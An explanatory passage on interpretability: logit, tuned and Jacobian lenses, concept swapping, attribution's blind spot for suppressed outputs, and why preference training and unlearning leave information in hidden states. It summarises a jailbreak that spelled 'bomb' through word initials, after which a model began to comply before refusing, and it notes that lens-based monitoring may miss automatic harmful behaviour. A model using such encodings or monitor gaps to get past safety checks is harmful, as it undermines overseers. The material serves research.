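With the logit lens, nobody has to choose a property beforehand. It applies the model's final step to an earlier hidden state, as if the remaining layers added nothing:

logit lens(h) = softmax( W_U · norm(h) )

Here W_U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the final normalisation. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, tries this on the 34-layer model Gemma 3 4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the middle layers the lens gives fillers such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. "Spider" is not in the prompt, so the lens has picked up an intermediate step.

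The logit lens works less well in earlier layers, because those layers encode information differently from the last one. The tuned lens corrects for this by giving each layer its own matrix A and constant vector b, trained to make the result match the model's final output:

tuned lens(h) = softmax( W_U · norm(A · h + b) )

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that this training makes the tuned lens skip intermediate steps and predict the output. They compared lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, numbering its layers from 0 to 100 by depth. On a question whose answer was "red" and whose intermediate step was "Mars", the tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onwards. Intermediate steps sometimes appeared in its rankings, but below predictions of the output. In roughly the first third of the model,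 the tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens only because of b, which is the same for every input.

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains the skipping in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of three responses that Anthropic invited. A lens fitted by regression learns which final states usually follow from a given hidden state, so it includes conclusions that later layers normally reach, even if the model hasn't reached them yet.

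### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues propose a lens that measures the effect of a small change instead. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which here gives the rate at which each number in a final hidden state changes with each number in an earlier one. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, averages these tables:

J(ℓ) = average over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

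J-lens(h) = softmax( W_U · norm(J(ℓ) · h) )

Averaging over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens produces one matrix for each layer ℓ, which stands in for all the layers above ℓ. Replacing this matrix with the identity matrix, which leaves the hidden state unchanged, gives the logit lens.

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes two things: the words that a direction tends to promote in general, and what the model does with that direction in this particular context. Here are some invented effects of slightly strengthening a "France" direction:

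| Context | "France" | "Paris" | "French" | "Europe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A question about the capital | +1 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| A question about the language | +1 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| A question about the continent | +1 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Average | +1 | +0.67 | +0.67 | +0.67 |

In each context taken alone, the lens would rank the answer above "France". "France" comes first only in the average, because it is the only word that gains in every context. Averaging over a thousand unrelated passages shrinks effects specific to one kind of question much further. The J-lens therefore estimates what a hidden state disposes the model to say, now or later, across many contexts. The average discards the derivatives specific to the current context, but what the model says in that context depends on them.

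Including later positions makes a large difference to the J-lens. In Nanda's example, a model retrieves "basketball" as soon as it processes "Michael Jordan", although "basketball" is an unlikely next word. He notes that in Gurnee and colleagues' measurements, versions of the J-lens restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens.

Those measurements used six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps. The J-lens identified the steps most reliably in all six, though its lead over the logit lens was small for two-step facts. However, it was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the model's next word through most of the network. In the web-spinning example on Gemma, *J-Space* reports that the J-lens shows "Spiders" at layer 21, several layers before the logit lens shows anything similar.

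The J-lens can also detect computation that the model does while writing unrelated text. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2. While the model copied the sentence, the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" in successively later layers.

### Swapping one concept for another

To find out whether the model uses these words, Gurnee and colleagues edited them. The J-lens assigns a direction to every token in the vocabulary, so they could measure how much of a hidden state lay along the "spider" and "ant" directions, exchange the two amounts, and leave everything else unchanged. If V holds the two directions as columns and V⁺ is its pseudoinverse, which recovers the amounts even when the directions overlap, then

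c = V⁺ · h

h′ = h + V · (c with its two entries exchanged − c)

This edit changed Sonnet 4.5's top answer to the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" from 8 to 6. Similar swaps on 50 such two-step questions produced the answer implied by the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

This shows that the lens directions can change an answer, but other directions might work equally well. To test this, the researchers built representations of concepts without the lens. They recorded the hidden state just before the model replied to "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split the resulting vector into a lens-readable part, which was the best approximation from 16 lens directions with positive weights, and a remainder. The lens-readable part accounted for a median of 6–7% of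 the vector's variance.

They then asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as sports, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped its choice for another item that had not been among its ten most likely answers. A second experiment did the same for the unspoken steps in 90 two-step questions. For this experiment, they built the vectors from prompts that implied the same step in different ways, and the part the lens could read accounted for about 10–15% of the variance.

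| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item: new item in the top five | Two-step questions: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| The lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The lens-readable part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the lens-readable part of the state held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The gap between 59% and 5% is less surprising than it looks, because the researchers chose the lens directions for their effect on what the model says. They also rescaled the two parts to the same length. Before rescaling, the part with 6–7% of the variance is only about a quarter as long as the remainder, so the comparison shows which part has more effect when the two are equally long, not which has more effect at its original length.

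The two-step questions are better evidence that the model uses the lens-readable part, because the model never outputs the intermediate word. The remainder had some effect on these questions, but most of that effect disappeared when the researchers prevented the remainder from changing the lens-readable part in later layers. Much of the remainder's influence therefore seems to pass through the lens-readable part.

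### When the lens and the computation disagree

A word that appears in the lens may have no effect on the model's current task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages that never named the language they were written in. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the model had to name the language, name an author who wrote in it, or continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the named language to French and the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so the continuation did not depend on the word in the lens. Results were similar across eight passages.

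The lens can also miss information that the model is using. When the model continued a passage with fixed-width lines, it broke the lines in about the right place, which requires some representation of their length. But the lens showed no numbers, and swapping all counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. A model can evidently keep the same information in a form the lens can read for some tasks and in another form for others.

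Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. In the most severe version, accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero, while sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions were almost unaffected. Accuracy on school mathematics fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, overstates the experiment by describing it as deleting the entire "J-space" (whatever a few lens directions can represent), when it removed only the strongest directions.

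Some of the gaps come from the definition of the J-lens. It has one direction per token, so it can identify only concepts that fit in one token. "Prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to connect them. The list of words also doesn't show how they relate to one another, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could describe a correct answer or three separate topics. Some lists make no sense to the researchers. Telling a model to ignore a concept can also make that concept appear in the list.

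In roughly the first third of the model, the readings are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers have no content that the model could put into words or have some that the average Jacobian fails to decode. Failing to find information in a reading there is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent.

A more basic limit is that the J-lens detects information a model could put into words, so it may miss information that influences the model but never becomes available for it to say. Gurnee and colleagues accept that the lens could therefore miss harmful behaviour that training has made automatic, and they do not claim that monitoring with it would be enough to catch such behaviour.

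### Commentaries and replication

Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, argue in their commentary that the lens may only approximate the model's working store. A vocabulary has separate tokens for "Dog", "DOG" and "chien", while the model might have one representation for all three and another for "sheepdog", which has no token of its own. They accept that some representations are unusually available for report and reasoning, but they aren't convinced that these form a single system. The lens selects directions that promote words, so it could group representations that reach the output by unrelated mechanisms.

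The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it from a small shared store to many specialised processes. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, consider the result a landmark. They objected mainly that the first draft didn't show information entering the store in an all-or-nothing way.

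Gurnee and colleagues replied with a new experiment in which they blended the embeddings of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", using 16 pairs and 40 sentences. As they changed the blend, the hidden state shifted gradually in early layers. From about layer 38 onward, it switched abruptly from one country to the other. They measured this without the J-lens, so it is independent evidence that processing changes near the depth where the lens's output becomes readable.

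Dehaene and Naccache also thought that about 25 active lens directions at a time was a lot compared with human working memory. Further analysis found only one or two coherent ideas per layer, and around six in total. Several directions often describe the same idea, so the number of words in the lens is not the number of separate thoughts. None of this settles whether the model has experiences, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that.

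Nanda's commentary includes a partial replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, with a lens averaged over only 25 passages. Swapping concepts had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported. The tests on multilingual prompts and misspelled words also replicated, but those on poetry and arithmetic did not. Nanda says this may be due to mistakes in the replication or to the model being weaker.

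Nanda's results on two-step facts raise a more serious doubt, because in Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step. This could happen if "France" and "Paris" share a general direction for French things, so that editing "France" partly edits "Paris". The model would then not need to work out the country first. Nanda suspects his questions were too easy to require two real steps.

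Gurnee and colleagues tested this explanation in Claude by making the swaps at different depths. Swapping the intermediate step took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answer, which a shared direction would not explain. Nanda finds this convincing for Claude. The evidence that models hold unspoken steps in a form the lens can read is therefore much stronger for Claude than for the open model.

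Nanda and his students also found that Qwen's single Chinese tokens for phrases such as "what does this mean" appeared in the J-lens after ambiguous sentences. This might not have been visible with an English vocabulary. Steering the hidden states away from those tokens' directions made the model less likely to recognise puns, although removing the directions had little effect. Nanda calls these results preliminary, since strong steering can also just disrupt the model. He expects the J-lens to be more useful for suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour than for confirming them.

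## What can attribution show when the expected output never appears?

Backward attribution starts from a target and divides credit for that target alone. If a model prints "spoon" where a reader expected "knife", the natural trace starts from "spoon" and may leave out the part of the network that suppressed "knife". Researchers can often find that part, but only if they trace "knife" or something connected with it inside the network.

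### A banned word with a logit of zero

Suppose a prompt bans the word "knife" and the model has only two candidates for its next word, "knife" and "spoon". One attention head copies the banned word from the prompt and adds 6 to its logit. Another head reads the same word and subtracts 7. The rest of the network adds 1, so the logit of "knife" is 0. "Spoon" has a logit of 5, none of which comes from the banned word. The probability of "knife" is therefore

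P("knife") = e⁰ / (e⁰ + e⁵) = 0.0067

The banned word's net credit for the "knife" logit is 6 − 7 = −1. That looks like a slight push against "knife", although 13 units flowed from the banned word through the two heads.

Attribution of the "spoon" logit gives the banned word no credit, because that logit doesn't depend on it. This is correct, but it doesn't show what happened to "knife". Contrastive attribution, with the "knife" logit minus the "spoon" logit as the target, does give the banned word credit, but only the net value of −1.

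Removing parts of the example gives a mixed picture:

| What is removed | "knife" logit | P("knife") |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.0067 |
| The banned word | 1 | 0.018 |
| The suppressing head | 7 | 0.88 |
| The copying head, if suppression continues | −6 | 0.00002 |
| The copying head, if suppression stops too | 1 | 0.018 |

Deleting the banned word removes the source that both heads read, so the probability of "knife" rises only to 0.018. A leave-one-out test would correctly show that the word had little effect on the output, since the model would almost certainly have printed "spoon" without it. The test would not show how much the output depended on the suppressing head. Without that head, the model would have printed "knife" 88% of the time.

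### Probability as a target

Using the probability of "knife" as the target makes the suppression harder to see. The rate at which each possible target changes with the "knife" logit is:

- for the logit itself, 1
- for the log-probability, 1 − P = 0.993
- for the probability, P × (1 − P) = 0.0066

A gradient-based method applied to the probability of "knife" multiplies the suppressing head's −7 by the gradient, 0.0066, and gives the head a score of about −0.05. But removing the head would raise the probability by 0.87. The probability curve is nearly flat where "knife" is very unlikely, so the gradient there barely reflects how steeply the curve rises further along.

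The log-probability avoids this problem for an unlikely word but not for a likely one. For "spoon", whose probability is 0.9933, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the word's own logit is only 0.0067. Heimersheim and Nanda also point out that a word's log-probability can rise because its own logit went up or because a competitor's went down, and that these changes probably have different mechanisms.

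Saturation can also affect methods that intervene on the model instead of using gradients. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested whether patching finds two heads in GPT-2 Small that lower the correct name's logit on the Mary-and-John task. They restored each head's original output in a run on an altered prompt, then measured how the model's output changed. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average.

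When Zhang and Nanda altered the prompt to repeat the other name, the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03. Because a probability cannot fall below zero, no head could lower that average by more than 0.03, and a head had to lower it by 0.027 to be detected. One of the two heads lowered it by 0.022, so the test missed it. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability was 0.0005 and the test missed both heads. The difference between the two names' logits revealed both heads in each experiment, because logits have no lower limit.

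*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, gives the same reason for using logits. But it also argues for looking at probabilities, because they make it easier to see whether a component affects the answer specifically or the whole vocabulary. That is a good reason to report both, though I would not use probability alone to look for suppression.

### Copy suppression in GPT-2 Small

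The suppressing head in the example has a real counterpart in *Copy Suppression*, a head that lowers the logit of "love" after "All's fair in love and". A trace of the printed word "war" could easily miss this head, because its main direct effect is on the logit of "love". Earlier researchers had noticed the head on the Mary-and-John task, where it lowers the correct name's logit. McDougall and colleagues then worked out its main role by studying its behavior on ordinary web text.

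They sampled from the 5% of predictions on which the head had the most effect. These predictions accounted for half of the head's benefit to the model. In 80% of the sample, three things were true:

1. Earlier layers ranked a word from the context among the ten most likely next words.
2. That word was one of the two positions that the head attended to most.
3. It was also among the ten words whose logits the head lowered most.

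For instance, after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe", the head lowers the logit for "Adobe", which makes the correct next word, "passwords", more likely.

The head's weights show the same pattern. McDougall and colleagues calculated what the head would write if it attended to a single word. For 84.7% of GPT-2 Small's vocabulary, the word itself was among the ten whose logits fell most. They also calculated where the head would attend if the model were predicting a single word, and in 95.7% of cases it gave that word the highest score. These calculations use simplified inputs and, as McDougall and colleagues acknowledge, don't fully match how the head behaves on real text.

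To find out how much of the head's work this explains, they removed everything the head did except attend to predicted words and lower their logits. They then measured how far the model's probabilities moved:

share explained = 1 − (average change with only copy suppression left / average change with the head's direct effect removed)

The result was the 76.9% mentioned earlier, rising to 88.1% on the 1% of predictions where removing the head did the most damage. So the description fits best where the head matters most, although it doesn't predict exactly when the head will act or how strongly.

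Heads like this can also make a circuit look more complete than it is. Suppose two heads each add 6 to an answer's logit and another subtracts 6, for a total of 6. A circuit that contains just one of the helpful heads reproduces that total, although it omits the other helpful head and the suppressing one. Heimersheim and Nanda described this as an unsolved problem in 2024. One proposal is to compare the circuit's probabilities for the whole vocabulary with the model's, which penalises deviations in either direction, but the comparison then includes differences unrelated to the task.

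### Does the suppressing head read the copying head's output?

In GPT-2 Small, the suppressing head comes after the heads that copy the word and responds to what they write. Disabling the copying heads also stops much of the suppression, as in the last row of the table. On the Mary-and-John task, McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the model's self-repair to its two suppressing heads.

The arrangement can differ in other models. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes small transformers in which the suppressing head works in parallel with the copying head and cannot read its output. Disabling the copying head would leave the suppression in place, as in the fourth row of the table. The paper suggests that suppression in these models slightly adjusts the dominant copying head, since a head can hardly correct mistakes in output it can't read.

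Path patching, described earlier, can distinguish a head that affects the output only through a later head from one whose direct effect on the output is partly cancelled by a later head.

McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression in GPT-2 Medium and, more weakly, in the Pythia models, but they didn't work out its mechanism there. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, followed a related kind of head in Pythia during training. Early in training, these models temporarily prefer the repeated name on the Mary-and-John task. After 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, Pythia 160M preferred the correct name on only 31.7% of prompts, below the 50% expected from guessing.

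Heads that copied the repeated name were partly responsible. Dahiya and Blondin replaced these heads' outputs with averages from prompts with no repeated name, and the correct name gained 0.80 on the repeated name. When they changed the name only at its first mention, where the heads read it, the heads' contribution moved towards the new name. This is good evidence that the heads were copying the name and not just raising its logit for some unrelated reason.

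Early in training, the head that suppresses the repeated name in the finished model gave that name less than 1% of its attention. Dahiya and Blondin copied the finished head's weights into the early model. In Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, this produced between 35% and 68% of the improvement in the logit difference that the models reached by the end of training.

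So one head can do a lot to keep a name out of the output, even in a model whose other parts are still at an early stage. The comparison with GPT-2 Small is inexact, since the suppressing heads there lower the correct name's score on this task, because earlier heads copy that name, while the Pythia heads lower the wrong name's score.

### When two effects nearly cancel

Cancellation causes additional trouble for attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a patch from a gradient. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, split a component's total effect into two parts:

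total effect = direct effect on the output + indirect effect through later components

Suppose a copying head directly raises a word's score by 6 but indirectly lowers it by 5, because it causes a later head to suppress the word. Its total effect is 1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 20%, the estimated total becomes 6 − 6 = 0, and the head disappears from the results.

Kramár and colleagues looked for evidence of this by dividing the size of each component's direct effect by the size of its total effect. In the example, this ratio is 6. Among components with any direct effect, the median ratio was 0.77. Three components that attribution patching had badly underrated had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The two high ratios fit the explanation. The third component had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between different indirect routes.

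Their correction, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. Blocking the layer that contains the suppressing head leaves the copying head with its direct effect of 6. GradDrop then averages the absolute values of the estimates, so positive and negative parts can no longer cancel. A model with 80 layers needs 80 extra backward passes. Taking absolute values also discards the sign, so the result shows that a component matters but not whether it supports or suppresses the output.

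*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) uses attribution patching on every head, scores the reliability of each estimate, and corrects only the doubtful ones with a second-order term, which accounts for how the gradient changes. This should help with curved functions, but it may not be enough for a large change. If the target is the probability of "knife", the second-order estimate for removing the suppressing head is 0.21, which is better than the first-order estimate of 0.05 but still far below the true 0.87.

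### Features that stay inactive

A network can also suppress an output before anything promotes it in the logits. Ameisen and colleagues' graphs leave out inactive features by default.

Suppose a "can't answer" feature becomes active when its total input exceeds 1. Features for the chat format contribute 4 and features for a famous person contribute −6, so the total is −2 and the feature stays inactive. An unrelated volcano feature has an input of 0, so it is inactive too. The graph omits both, although only the "can't answer" feature would have become active without the −6 from the famous-person features.

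Lindsey and colleagues found a circuit like this in Claude 3.5 Haiku by comparing two questions. One question was which sport Michael Batkin plays, and the model responded with an apology and wrote that it could find no record of him. The graph for the start of the apology contained a group of "can't answer" features. Features for the chat format activate this group by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen it.

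When asked the same question about Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball". The "can't answer" features were inactive or weaker, so a standard graph of the word "Basketball" would show little of their role. But Lindsey and colleagues already knew from the Batkin question which features to look for. They traced those features on the Jordan question and found that features for known people and known answers were inhibiting the "can't answer" features.

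Interventions supported this account. Strengthening the known-person and known-answer features made the model name an apparently random sport for Batkin, sometimes chess. Weakening the known-answer features on the Jordan question sometimes led to replies such as "Underspecified". But activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model refuse to answer the Jordan question. The interventions also generally had to be very strong, as in many of the paper's other experiments.

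The same circuit may explain some false answers. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. Several known-person and known-answer features were weakly active, presumably because the model recognised his name. Suppressing these features substantially made the "can't answer" features more active and eventually produced a refusal. Tracing only the false title might show where it came from, but not why the model didn't refuse to answer.

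Inactive features also matter for safety. Lindsey and colleagues studied a prompt that spelled "bomb" with the initials of four words and asked how to make one. Haiku wrote out the word and started to comply before refusing. Graphs for the first words after "bomb" showed copying and grammar, but not why the model hadn't already refused.

The researchers compared the encoded request with the direct question, which the model refuses immediately. Two features related to refusal or harmful requests were active on the decoded word, but only at about 30% and 10% of their highest levels on the direct question. The researchers suspected that the model had not yet connected the word with the request for instructions. To test this, they activated a feature for making a bomb at ten times its later level, and the model could then refuse at once. This supports their explanation, although such a strong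 intervention may do more than restore a missing connection. The intervention worked only when attention patterns could change, so a graph with frozen attention would have missed part of the effect.

Studying the weights between all features, instead of one prompt at a time, may still miss inhibition. Many of these weights have no practical effect, so researchers need to filter them, and an obvious filter keeps only the weights between features that are often active together. But if one feature consistently suppresses another, the two will rarely be active together. Ameisen and colleagues warn that such a filter would discard the inhibitory weights that matter here.

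### Choosing what to look for

The simplest remedy is to use the unsaid word's logit as the target. In the knife example, this recovers both the 6 and the −7. Standard attribution graphs start from the most likely words and weight them by probability, so "knife" would get a weight of 0.0067 and "spoon" 0.9933, if "knife" were included at all. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), a method for locating knowledge in attribution graphs, instead gives one chosen logit the full weight. This also makes the shares comparable between two graphs.

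A researcher still has to choose which word to test. The network might have suppressed "cleaver" instead, or a phrase of several tokens that has no single logit. Software can quickly calculate every component's direct contribution to every word in the vocabulary, but the researcher then has to decide which of thousands of cancellations to examine.

Reporting positive and negative contributions separately keeps a large cancellation from looking like no effect. The banned word would score +6 and −7 instead of −1. Unlike the net score, these totals depend on how finely one divides the network. If the copying head's 6 is the sum of 8 from one part of its output and −2 from another, counting the parts separately raises the sum of absolute values from 13 to 17, although the model has not changed. Some cancellation is also routine, because neighbouring layers in many models partly reverse each other.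 A large negative total is therefore more informative when it is larger than on similar prompts without the ban.

Attribution can also trace a quantity inside the network. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest targets such as the attention a head pays to a name, the activity of a neuron or feature, or the value of a probe. In the knife example, one could trace the suppressing head's attention to the banned word to find out what directed it there. For an inactive feature, the target has to be its input before the threshold, because its activity is flat at zero and so has zero gradient. The input of −2 can still be divided into contributions of 4 and −6.

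This requires knowing which head or feature to examine. Ameisen and colleagues note that researchers can add a suspected inactive feature to a graph by hand, but doing so gives up one of the method's main benefits, revealing mechanisms nobody suspected. Negative edges can sometimes provide a clue. In *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of an image-generating model, attribution graphs for prompts about dogs contained features with negative edges that seemed to suppress cat features. The study also found that changing one concept into another required intervening on both the suppressing features and those for the original concept.

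Matched prompts can help when nobody knows which feature is missing. Lindsey and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing pairs of prompts about known and unknown people, such as Jordan and Batkin, and focusing on features that were active for at least one prompt in each pair. For the kitchen prompt, changing "without mentioning a knife" to "while mentioning a knife" would remove the ban but keep the word. Another version could replace "knife" with "fork", so that the ban applies to a different word.

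Each comparison leaves out whatever the two prompts share. If the model has a general mechanism for obeying bans, comparing a knife ban with a fork ban won't reveal it. So choosing the second prompt also requires guessing what is missing, though the guess is usually less specific than naming a word or feature.

Ameisen and colleagues suggest a more automatic search that disables active features and records which inactive ones become active. This would find the "can't answer" feature in the example, because removing the −6 raises its input to 4. But if two separate groups of features each contributed −6, removing either one would leave the input at −2, and the search would miss the feature unless it tested combinations.

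### Filters outside the network

An outside filter is easier to investigate because it leaves the network's computation intact. Suppose the knife example had no suppressing head, but a token mask forced the model to print "spoon". Before masking, "knife" would rank first, with a logit of 7 and a probability of 88%, so a researcher could read the missing word from the raw logits instead of guessing it. Attribution would then work as usual, assigning 6 of the 7 to the copying head and 1 to the rest of the network.

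Attribution has to target the logit for "knife" before the mask. After the mask, the probability of "knife" is zero whatever the network computes, so its gradient is also zero and attribution assigns no credit to any component.

The trace also requires the network's activations. If nobody saved them, anyone with the model's weights can recompute them from the full prompt and the text printed so far, apart from small numerical differences. The prompt and text are enough because, under a token mask, the model continues from the words it printed. A user who receives only the text from a commercial service usually has neither the activations nor the weights, so mainly the developer can run the trace.

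Some filters instead read a finished answer and replace it with a standard refusal. If the service saved the original answer, a researcher who has the model's weights and the prompt can recompute the activations and trace any word in it, even though the user never saw it. Otherwise, running the prompt again may produce a different answer because the model samples its words at random, so recovering the original requires the same random choices as well as the same weights and prompt.

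## Why does information remain in the hidden states when it is not said?

Information that is not said remains in the hidden states partly because a transformer's design makes it easier to add information than to erase it. The other reason is that training usually rewards or penalises what a model writes, without directly targeting its hidden states.

### What the design leaves in place

Layers only add to the residual stream, so information stays there until a later component writes its opposite. If the state contains 3 units along a "knife" direction, a component has to write −3 along that direction to remove them, so its output has to depend on the amount already there. A component that writes −2 on every prompt would leave 1 unit in this case and −2 on a prompt that started with none.

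This is true of ordinary transformers, but it doesn't guarantee that a read-out can recover the information. Another component may write along the same direction, and we can't tell from a total of 4 how much came from "knife". Models may leave content in place because erasing it would bring little benefit, but this is only a hypothesis. Some heads and layers do cancel what earlier ones wrote.

A transformer's design prevents later text from changing stored keys and values, so a ban that comes after "knife" leaves everything stored at that word unchanged. The ban can only affect later positions, where heads may attend less to "knife" or write output that counteracts it. Every new token reads from the same stored keys and values, so the suppression has to work again each time.

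Information can also sit in the final hidden state without affecting the next word. In the invented model from the first section, the unembedding vectors are (2, 1) for "knife" and (1, 2) for "spoon". The state (3, 4) gives logits of 10 and 11, and the state (13, 14) gives 40 and 41. The probabilities are the same because the logits differ by 1 in both cases. The model could therefore store any number along the direction (1, 1) without changing the probability of either word.

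Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, turn this into a theorem. For a direction v of length one, they define the output's sensitivity as

Δ(v) = min over λ of the largest |u_i · v − λ| for any token i

where u_i is a token's unembedding vector. If Δ(v) is small, moving along v adds nearly the same number to every logit, and the softmax cancels it. They then prove two bounds:

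information about the secret in the hidden state ≥ ½ log(1 + N/τ²)

information about the secret in the output, given the prompt ≤ Δ(v)² × Var(μ)

Here μ is the average position along v for each possible secret, N measures how widely those averages spread, and τ² is the random variation around them. The proof assumes this variation is normally distributed and independent of the secret. Only the second bound contains Δ(v), so the hidden state can hold a lot of information about the secret while the output reveals almost none.

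The theorem shows that this can happen, but not that real models store secrets this way. A vocabulary usually has far more tokens than a hidden state has numbers, so a direction with no effect at all on the output may not exist. The second bound also assumes that the prompt is known. If each question has one correct answer, the prompt determines the answer, so this measure of leakage is zero even for a model that prints the answer. The example with (13, 14) doesn't depend on that measure.

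A direction in the hidden state that doesn't help predict the next word may still help predict a later one. Training scores the prediction of every token in a text, and the gradient for a late token passes back through the keys and values of earlier positions. Training can therefore favor storing information at an earlier position even if it is useful only at a later one. This pressure exists, but it is a hypothesis that it explains why a particular piece of information persists. To test that, researchers would have to remove the information and check the later words.

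The J-lens provides some suggestive evidence. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five while following an instruction to introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the output.

A model may also keep information to check whether it is following instructions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that, in a post-trained model, the lens showed "fictional" while the model played a character and "damn" when it failed to suppress a thought. These words look like signs of monitoring, but a word can appear in the lens without having any effect. A model could avoid a word without any such check, through a fixed penalty on that word's logit.

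### Preference training that bypasses a behaviour

Developers often train models to prefer some answers to others. One method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains on pairs of continuations. It makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other, while limiting how far the model drifts from a frozen copy of the original.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied how DPO reduces toxic language in GPT-2 Medium. They treated an MLP as a sum over its neurons:

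MLP output = sum over i of σ(k_i · x) × v_i

A neuron's key vector k_i determines when the neuron becomes active, and its value vector v_i is what the neuron then writes. (These are not the keys and values of attention.) The function σ uses the match between k_i and the state x to set how active the neuron is.

Researchers trained a probe to recognise toxic comments and selected the 128 neurons whose value vectors were closest to the probe's direction. The vectors they examined mostly promoted insults and obscenities. Subtracting one of them from the last layer lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, so these vectors could affect the output.

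DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations lowered the score further, to 0.208, but hardly changed the weights. Every parameter had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, and the toxic value vectors were essentially unchanged. DPO instead changed how strongly the neurons with those vectors responded.

Suppose a toxic neuron has the key (1, 0) and the state is (0.5, 2). Their dot product is 0.5, so the neuron is active. If earlier layers shift the state by (−0.6, 0), the dot product becomes −0.1 and the neuron writes almost nothing, although its weights are unchanged. Lee and colleagues found a shift of this kind, spread over many neurons in earlier layers. Most of those neurons were inactive, but GPT-2's activation function gives inactive neurons a slightly negative activity instead of zero, so thousands of tiny changes to their value vectors could add up.

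Making seven toxic neurons easier to activate raised the toxicity score to 0.458, about where it had been before DPO, with almost no change in the measures of language quality. This is good evidence that training had left the capability in the weights. It does not show that toxic content was present in the hidden states while the model wrote polite text, because on this account the neurons that would have added that content were mostly inactive.

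Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), including Lee, dispute part of this account in a later paper, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*. In four models that had not undergone DPO, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activity after DPO. This reproduced 23.9% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 Medium, 16.5% in Mistral 7B, 3.1% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5% in Gemma 2 2B. Reduced activity in these neurons therefore explains only a small part of DPO's effect, especially in Llama and Gemma.

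In every model, slightly more than half of MLP neurons moved the state away from the toxic direction after DPO, while the rest moved it closer. Copying only the helpful neurons' activations lowered toxicity more than DPO did in two models and nearly as much in the other two. This comparison favours the helpful neurons because it leaves out the ones that worked against them, but it still supports the view that many small changes matter more than a few silenced neurons. Yang and colleagues also found that the value vectors kept a cosine similarity of 0.99 with their values before DPO, which confirms that DPO leaves the old weights largely in place.

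Where the change happens may depend on the model and the training method. In *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) copied whole layers of activations between the original and preference-trained versions of Llama 3.2 1B. The middle layers determined whether the model favoured the preferred answers, while early and late layers had little effect. This seems to conflict with a change spread throughout the network, although many small weight changes could still have their main effect in the middle layers.

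*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compares six preference-training methods on three architectures. Two methods tended to make preferences easier to decode with a linear probe. DPO and one other method often rotated or weakened features, which made preferences harder to decode, and the remaining two largely preserved the original geometry. A probe may therefore do worse after training because the information has changed form.

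### What unlearning leaves behind

Unlearning is meant to remove particular material from a trained model, such as private details or hazardous knowledge. The most direct way is to retrain from scratch without that material, but this is too expensive for large models. Most methods instead adjust the existing weights, usually by making the unwanted answers less likely while preserving the model's other abilities.

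Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, trained linear probes to tell whether a text belonged to the set a model was supposed to forget. The probes still succeeded after every major unlearning method tested, on two benchmarks, including TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors.

They then compared the model before and after unlearning:

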